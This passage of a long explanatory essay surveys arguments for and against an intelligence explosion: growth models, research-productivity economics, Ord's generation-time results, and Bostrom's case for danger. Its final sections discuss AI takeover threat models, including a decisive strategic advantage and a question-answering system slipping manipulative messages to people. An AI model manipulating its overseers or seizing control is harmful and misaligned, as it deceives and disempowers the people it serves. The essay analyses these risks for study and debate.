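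Chalmers had already made the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His version needs only some ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, if good programmers can write programs that program better than they do. Each other ability may or may not rise along with it, and Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. Kelly's own list of possible future minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

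Kelly also argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This may be true of two machines that cost the same to build and run, but a large general system could still beat a person at most things, just as a modern phone takes better photographs than many old cameras did.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, reached a similar conclusion in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) using the mathematical "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist and that every intelligence is specialised, an octopus's in being an octopus and a person's in being a person. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply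 to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The theorem is correct, but its average includes worlds without any patterns. If every possible sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a coin that had come up heads a thousand times in a row would still have a fifty-fifty chance of heads on the next toss, and nobody could learn anything from the past. Yudkowsky contrasts several ways of predicting tosses in a world that does have patterns. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works perfectly only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), learns any coin's bias from past tosses, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on the 73 percent coin as the fixed rule. A person can also notice that the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses.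 Each predictor works in a wider range of worlds than the one before, so one mind can be more general than another even if none is good at everything.

### Brains, tools and culture

Chollet's other main objection was that a brain achieves little by itself. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a few thousand words and no writing. If brainpower decided what people can do, Chollet argued, those with the highest IQs would be solving the great unsolved problems and taking over the world. No individual has ever built an AI. It takes a civilisation, with books, computers and thousands of researchers, so in his view a single AI could no more build a greater AI than a single person could. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, which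 is an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including by using tools.

Yudkowsky replies that the most gifted people are a poor guide to what a machine could do, because all human brains share nearly the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but humans, who are also primates, did. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program announced in 2017, which started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after playing against itself for three days. A large group also doesn't necessarily think better than one person. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who chose their moves together online.

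Go is a favourable case for Yudkowsky, however. Its rules never change, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has a clear winner. AI researchers have to train a new design to find out whether it works, and even then they may disagree about whether it is better. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no machine can outdo a civilisation's accumulated skill, but it doesn't show that a machine could easily do the same in AI research.

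The objection has lost more of its force for a different reason. Chollet pictured a superhuman brain without the culture that makes brains useful. Developers now train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models start with much of that culture, and a developer can copy a trained model without training the copy again. A machine may still depend on civilisation for its chips and electricity, but Chollet's comparison with one isolated person no longer fits it very well.

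### Faster or smarter

A machine that can draw on all of human culture might still only think faster than people, not better. Vinge raised this doubt in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion" that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, in which machines design faster chips, think faster on them, and so design the next chips sooner.

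In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examined the difference between thinking faster and being more intelligent. He described a society of simulated people in a simulated world, run on a computer that keeps getting faster. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks and weather would speed up along with their thoughts. People outside would see the society's history accelerate until they could no longer follow it. To them it would look like an explosion of some kind, even though none of the inhabitants would have become more intelligent.

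In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow minds that run a million times faster than a brain. In about 21 hours, a mind that fast would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. Yudkowsky finds it absurd to suppose that such a mind would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. He nevertheless expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and notes that humans became the dominant species without having the fastest neurons.

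Kelly thinks speed would help less than this, and calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Cells grow at their own pace, so experiments on ageing take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, so someone has to check it against the real thing. Kelly makes the same argument about AI, since inventing a better mind takes data and a lot of trial and error.

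Kelly is surely right that thought can't replace experiments, but the delay they cause depends on the field. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, where they don't have to wait for cells to grow. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress fifty times as fast, which allows for losing 95 percent of the speedup to waiting for their computers. He guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

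### Harder problems and physical limits

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth in their intelligence would keep accelerating until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, which had fitted the past closely, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

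Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry spent vastly more on research, while the progress from a given amount of research fell eighteen-fold. Machines that replaced human researchers would still be left with the harder ideas.

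The chip figures also support the other side. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, far more than the eighteen-fold rise in difficulty. Human researchers couldn't turn the extra transistors into more researchers. But if machines had done the research, and their number had grown even roughly in step with computing power, the number of researchers could have grown many times more than the difficulty did. The pond and chip examples can't show whether this would happen in AI, which would have to be measured.

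Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a program's work can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole program runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to the whole process of improving AI, which includes mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round a bottleneck, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when some resource ran short. An AI could also begin by improving its software. To show how large these gains can be, he compares two chess systems in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, scored about 3,200 on roughly a fifth of the computing power. But software gains could run out as well, and the AI would then have to wait for factories to be built.

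Computer hardware has physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers force too much energy through them. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that growth must end somewhere, but calls it a fallacy to conclude that it will therefore do no harm, since a supernova's heat is finite too. A limit would prevent superintelligence only if it lay not far above the human level, and Chalmers and Yudkowsky see no reason why it should. Thorstad mainly wants to rule out a rapid explosion. A limit that only slowed growth would do that, while leaving superintelligence possible.

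He also has evidence that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil similarly replied that AI advances level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity.

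This is good evidence against the view that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence. It is weaker evidence about intelligence itself, because of the problem with scales that Chalmers noticed. Chess ratings are designed so that a fixed gap in points means fixed odds, and a 400-point lead makes a player about a ten-to-one favourite. A program that gains 400 points twice has made only linear progress on this scale, but its odds against its original version have gone from even to about ten to one, and then to about a hundred to one.

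### The evidence from human brains

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to recast the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI can use its ability to make itself more able, much as an investor can put interest back into an account, and he asked how much further improvement each improvement produces. He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and explains it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which took place in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if each produces fewer than one.

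Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that improvement almost stops. For example, if an AI's gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work it puts in, a thousand units of work bring a gain of 3, and reinvesting that gain raises the total only to about 3.001. In a "combustion", each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement, and AI speeds up the world economy without any single machine getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky associates this outcome with the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about takeoff. In an "explosion", each improvement leads to well over one further improvement, and these follow quickly.

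Speed is a separate condition, as the Chicago experiment shows. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to run it for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down. It grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to build a chip factory for each improvement would be much easier to stop than one that could rewrite its software in an afternoon, even if both gained as much from each improvement.

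Yudkowsky expects an explosion, largely because of how human brains evolved. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically as brains improved, but the fossil record doesn't show that. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People can do vastly more than chimpanzees with a cortex only about four times as large. Evolution produced these gains through random mutation and a roughly constant selection pressure. Yudkowsky argues that for minds improving themselves, the pressure toward greater intelligence would grow as they got smarter, so they should improve much faster than evolution did.

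The analogy has several weaknesses, many of which Yudkowsky lists himself. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from a single change, the ability to build up knowledge over generations. A machine trained on human writing already has that benefit, so it can't gain it again. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, so equal periods needn't involve equal amounts of selection. What is hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. There is also a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. The comparison also depends on which species one chooses as milestones, and scientists didn't choose them to mark equal steps in intelligence.

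A larger problem is that no hominid ever redesigned its own brain, so the fossils are evidence about how hard it was for evolution to increase intelligence, but not about what happens when an intelligence improves itself. They also stop at the human level, where the argument about superintelligence begins. Yudkowsky answers, fairly, that nobody has a reason to expect further gains to suddenly become harder at that point. So the record is decent evidence against the claim that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more effort, but it can't show that a machine's gains would compound, or how fast.

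Yudkowsky also predicted that a machine improving itself without outside help would either get stuck or set off a fast intelligence explosion, and that anything in between was unlikely. His prediction doesn't cover the machines of 2026, which thousands of human researchers are helping to improve.

### No loop, or only a slow one

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts even feedback loops that soon fizzle out as recursive self-improvement, so someone can believe in recursive self-improvement but not in an intelligence explosion.

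Only a few of the objections would rule out the loop altogether. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, as Kelly claims, no machine could build a smarter one. The same would be true if humans were already as intelligent as anything can be, a possibility Kelly also raises. He allows that he could be wrong, and puts the chance of some kind of singularity above zero. Chollet's claim that no AI can build a more intelligent one would rule out a machine that improves itself without help.

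Yet Chollet thought there was a larger loop, in which civilisation as a whole had long been improving its own intelligence at a roughly linear pace, and that AI would simply become part of it. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, likewise points out that engineers already depend on programs for calculations no person could do, and use them to design still better tools. The result has been continued growth and no abrupt explosion. Both arguments are objections to acceleration, as are declining research productivity, bottlenecks, the time experiments take and any physical limit well above the human level. Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence is compatible with an accelerating loop, but raises doubts about whether the later machines would be smarter or only faster.

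The strength of an objection to accelerating intelligence depends on how much acceleration someone has claimed. A post on Princeton CITP's blog points out that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1 percent interest also grows exponentially. The singularity that Thorstad argues against requires much more, with intelligence continuing to accelerate through several orders of magnitude. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, attributes a more modest claim to Good, that a human-level machine would soon become significantly more than human, whatever happened afterwards. Thorstad's case is much weaker against that claim, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know.

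## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Ray Solomonoff put the acceleration premise into numbers in 1985. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems then take over the research. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI systems running on them do research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The ones after that take six months, three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. A graph of computer speed would climb ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at the end of the fourth year.

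This account comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, and the original model was more complicated. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the price of computing halved every four years, and that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. When the artificial ones equalled the humans, the price would halve every two years. The result also depended on the budget. If one year's spending, at the starting prices, could buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reached infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it took eleven years, and with a hundredth, twenty-one and a half. Cutting spending by 99 percent would therefore delay the infinity by about seventeen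 years but not prevent it.

Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. But he thought the artificial research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He compared the effect to giving people relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and the rest of a century's inventions in one year.

### Bostrom's formula

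Solomonoff's model covers only computing hardware, and nothing in it makes later improvements harder than earlier ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a formula for any method of making a mind more intelligent:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance makes intelligence rise twice as fast.

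Recalcitrance depends on the method used to raise intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he thought that better diet and public health soon bring steeply diminishing returns, while an AI project might improve its system a great deal just by buying more computers. A newly human-level AI might also gain a lot by quickly reading the whole internet. A participant in the group objected that such a system would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers have since trained language models in much that way, so this boost is no longer available.

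Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, a gain far too small for anyone to notice.

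In one of the two cases Bostrom worked through, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort to improve itself. A system twice as intelligent then improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

In the other case, recalcitrance falls. Before the crossover, steady human effort doubles the system's intelligence every eighteen months, which requires recalcitrance to halve with each doubling. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as the people do, and its contribution then grows with its intelligence. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after about 4.7 and the one after that about 2.7. The system is a thousand times as intelligent within 17.9 months of the crossover, and the curve reaches infinity at eighteen months.

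The weak point in Bostrom's calculation is the assumption of steady effort. He based the eighteen-month doubling time roughly on past progress in chips and software, but the chip industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more on research, as Thorstad's figures show. If effort was growing all along, recalcitrance fell more slowly than Bostrom assumed, and the doubling times after the crossover would shrink more slowly too.

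Recalcitrance could also rise. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers a system whose recalcitrance increases in step with its intelligence, perhaps because it makes the easy improvements first. It puts in more effort as it gets smarter, but each improvement takes correspondingly more effort, so intelligence rises by about the same amount each year. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly, so Benthall is not quite right that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. But Bostrom's conclusion does require that recalcitrance not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 6* lists this among the chapter's unstated assumptions.

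Benthall argues that prediction, which most intelligent work involves, is very hard to improve. A program that predicts by testing hypotheses against data can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until it makes no errors. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but only data can justify choosing them. Or it can get better data, which it has to collect from the outside world. This is a good argument that a program can't improve forever by thinking about itself, but it doesn't show how far away the limits are or how fast a program would approach them. An AI that designs a successor can also build in what it has learned, so the successor would start from better assumptions.

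### The growth exponent

Solomonoff's series, Bostrom's constant-recalcitrance case and Benthall's straight line are all examples of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the AI's capability or efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall speed. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly A affects its own growth. If p is 0, a more capable AI improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

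Each doubling of A requires twice as large a gain as the last. Going from 100 to 200 means gaining 100 points, and going from 200 to 400 means gaining 200. But at every stage A is also twice as large as at the matching stage of the previous doubling, so it rises 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months:

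| p | Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long as the last | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years | No finite total |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 12, 17, 24 | 75 years | No finite total |
| 1 | The same time | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | No finite total |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6 | 40 months | Infinity after 41 months |
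| 2 | Half as long | 12, 6, 3 | 24 months | Infinity just after that, at 24 months |

Each finite total is the sum of a series in which every term is a fixed fraction of the one before. That sum equals the first term divided by one minus the fraction. For p = 1.5, it is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Benthall's straight line has p = 0, constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, and the series 2, 1, ½ has p = 2. Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance case also approaches p = 2, once the AI does nearly all the work.

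Growth with p below 1 slows down in percentage terms but never stops. Real self-improvement could stop, as in the example where gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20 points. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can't produce such a halt in the popular economic models, but that this is only because their equations have a simple form.

The growth exponent p also doesn't determine how fast a takeoff would be. Proving that p is below 1 would rule out A reaching infinity in finite time, but not a very fast takeoff. Suppose p is 0.9 and the first doubling takes one day. Each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so growth isn't accelerating in the sense used here, yet A still rises a thousandfold in two weeks. If p is 1.1 and the first doubling takes ten years, A eventually reaches infinity, but the first thousandfold rise takes 75 years.

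### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that breaks it into two effects, each of which economists can try to estimate. Jones was describing the productivity of a whole economy, and economists have since applied the model to computer hardware, farming and medicine. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it:

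(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, meaning its rise as a proportion of its current level. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, since two teams may make the same discovery, and for steps that have to wait for others. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and usually take λ to be at most 1. In an afterthought to the 1985 paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity might do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything, while human colleagues have to put their thoughts into words. That would make λ greater than 1.

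The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given team can achieve to 2^(−0.4), or about 76 percent, of what it was. With a fixed number of human researchers, nothing else changes the growth rate, so p equals 1 − β. Here p is 0.6, and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Human researchers can sustain exponential progress only if their numbers keep growing.

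Automation changes this by making A part of the research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a world in which AI systems do all the research on AI software and A measures their efficiency. The research input is then the stock of compute multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. With the stock of compute held constant, I^λ grows as A^λ, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × A^λ, which is A^(λ−β). Multiplying both sides by A turns the growth rate back into dA/dt:

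dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β)

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then p = 1 + λ − β = 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the rate of progress by 1.52, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.76. Together they multiply it by 1.15, so the next doubling takes 87 percent as long. The effect of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty whenever λ is greater than β.

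Economists more often report the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If research input grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast. For example, if input grew by 2 percent a year and r were 1.5, efficiency would eventually grow by about 3 percent a year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains r in terms of doublings. If doubling the input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

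Because r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, r and p pass 1 together. Otherwise they are different numbers. The example with p = 1.2 has r = 1.5, and anyone who put 1.5 into the growth equation as the exponent would predict much too rapid an explosion. Here are four combinations, again with a first doubling of twelve months:

| λ | β | r | p | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
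| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 13.8 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 11.2 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10.4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.5 | 8.5 months |

The two rows with r = 1.5 accelerate at different rates, so r alone shows whether progress speeds up but not how sharply. Even when r is 6, p can't exceed 2 as long as λ is at most 1 and ideas don't get easier to find. Confusingly, Ord uses r for the growth exponent, which is p here.

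Epoch AI estimates values of r both above and below 1 for different kinds of software, and warns that the model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include this compute by splitting research into thinking and experiments. Only the thinking grows when AI improves, so λ is multiplied by the share that thinking contributes. If that share were half, the example's λ would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, below its β of 0.4, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

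They also add a ceiling because software can't become infinitely efficient. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is thirty doublings away. Progress then accelerates for only the first ten doublings, after which r is below 1. But ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so an explosion could take AI far beyond its starting point even if it spent most of its course slowing down.

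### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, whenever A grows faster than exponentially, it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result is specific to that equation. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A × log A, A still grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

In this case, the number of times A has doubled grows exponentially. Suppose A starts at 2, which is one doubling above 1, and the number of doublings doubles each year. A is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and over four billion after five. Successive doublings take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months. They keep getting shorter, but not quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

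Kurzweil, though closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this A log A version. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he thought it more plausible than a power of A above 1 because it avoided the vertical asymptote, saying it was hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Ord suggests that progress might be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this requires a narrow range of conditions. Duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow the growth, and raising the logarithm to a power even slightly above 1 brings the asymptote back.

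### Generation time

AI improves in steps, whereas all the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. A new training method doesn't help AI researchers until someone has trained a new model with it and that model has started work. Ord compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI, the generation time, or the time for one trip round the loop, ranges from seconds for scaffolding (the ordinary software that steers a model through a task) to months for training a model and decades for a new way of making chips.

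If each generation takes a fixed time, capability cannot reach a vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. It soon grows faster than any exponential. But if the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite after six months, when the version with generations has only reached 2.

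Infinity becomes possible again only if generations get shorter fast enough. If they last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability would go to infinity even if each generation added just ten points. If they last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, with the nth taking a year divided by n, the total time grows without limit, though it takes over 12,000 generations to fill ten years. Capability then never reaches infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.

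Solomonoff's series passes this test, because faster computers make the next generation both better and quicker to develop. Moravec later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential. If the nth generation of machines runs n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes a year, all the generations together take less than twenty months. If the nth runs only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

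Software improvements might also shorten the time each generation takes. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list training time as one of the main obstacles to accelerating progress, but argue that more efficient algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter. However, developers who use an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model in the original time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero, and expects each kind of loop to have a minimum generation time.

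If generations have a minimum length, and each one improves AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work and generations get shorter, the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start. It finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability. If the minimum were one month and each generation doubled efficiency, efficiency would increase by a factor of 4,096 in a year of the fast exponential phase.

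Ord's result removes the vertical asymptote from most realistic intelligence explosions, but not the danger. One of his comparisons shows how little the asymptote can matter. One AI multiplies its capability enormously in every generation, but its nth generation takes 1/n as long as its first, so it never reaches infinity. Another makes tiny, shrinking gains, but its nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 as long as its first, so it does reach infinity. If the first generation takes a year (a figure added here to make the example concrete), the AI with tiny gains needs about a century to get there. After ten years, it has added only about ten times what it gained in its first generation, and the other AI would have left it far behind almost at once. Ord makes a similar point about self-improvement that merely speeds up the human rate of progress tenfold. The curve would keep its shape, but society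 would have to absorb a decade of advances every year.

The theory also makes an explosion hard to recognise from the data. If some measure of AI rose by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, it would never reach infinity in a finite time, though an economist using dA/dt = kA^p might conclude from the first three months that it would. Measurements over a limited period can't settle the question without assumptions about what happens later, but Ord still counts a p above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

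### Efficiency and intelligence

In the model with p = 1 + λ − β, A is efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given stock of compute can supply. If A rises a millionfold, the same computers can run a million times as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He thinks the efficiency models may serve as a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. That seems reasonable if AI researchers can make AI more intelligent, but the efficiency models can't show that they can.

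The growth exponent also depends on the scale used for intelligence, as Chalmers's percentages did. If A grows exponentially, p is 1 for A but 0 for its logarithm. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends less on the scale, because when A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

Even an infinite result can be an artefact of the measure. Engineers often rate a system by how long it runs between failures. An AI that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails once in a thousand. At 100 percent, the average time between failures is infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

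## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the case for danger

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set out to show that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous, which fast growth alone doesn't establish. Good had dealt with control in a single proviso that the machine be docile, and Bostrom spent about half of his book on it. He started from the possibility of an intelligence explosion and went through the reasons people might have for not worrying about one: that no single machine could overpower everyone else, that a brilliant machine would also be wise, that a harmless goal would keep it harmless, or that tests would expose a dangerous system in time. He thought none of these was safe to rely on.

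The book opens with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl that will help build their nests and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind find that taming is hard to practise without an owl. Eden, in *Book Review*, thinks the fable should end the discussion, but the fable assumes that the owl would want to eat sparrows, which is the main thing a sceptic would dispute.

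### From growth to power

Bostrom described five paths to superintelligence. People might build an AI, simulate a human brain in detail, improve human brains biologically, connect brains to computers, or link people and machines into better organisations. He thought AI was the most likely to get there first. Because there are several paths, showing that one is blocked doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

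A project has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world. Whether the leading project gets one depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If the runner-up is six months behind and takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader has a superintelligence more than five months before its rival begins takeoff. With the same lead and a ten-year takeoff, the two go through nearly all of it together. The growth rate also matters, because a six-month lag leaves the rival with half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only a sixty-fourth if it doubles every month.

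In 2003 Bostrom had expected a superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. But it might not need weapons to control people. In a passage from the book, quoted by Eden, Bostrom warns that a system that only answers questions could slip manipulative messages into its answers, and that it "might not take many bits of communication" to make people do what it wants.

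Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* compares this advantage with the one the United States had in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons and did not conquer the world. The essay adds that a country run by someone like Genghis Khan might have. This is close to Bostrom's own point, because how a superintelligence used its power would also depend on what it wanted.

### Intelligence and goals

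Bostrom had worked out this part of the argument two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. There are a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a very complicated goal, or a highly intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might soon lose its intelligence.

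The thesis doesn't require that all goals be equally reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might lack the abilities needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

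Quillette explains "orthogonal" as "at variance with", which turns the orthogonality thesis into a prediction that machines will oppose people. Bostrom's thesis is weaker, and allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to calculating the digits of pi. To argue that a superintelligence probably will have bad goals, and not just that it could, he needs the further claim that good goals are harder to build in. He thought they were, and that the pi machine would probably be easier to make.

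### What almost any goal requires

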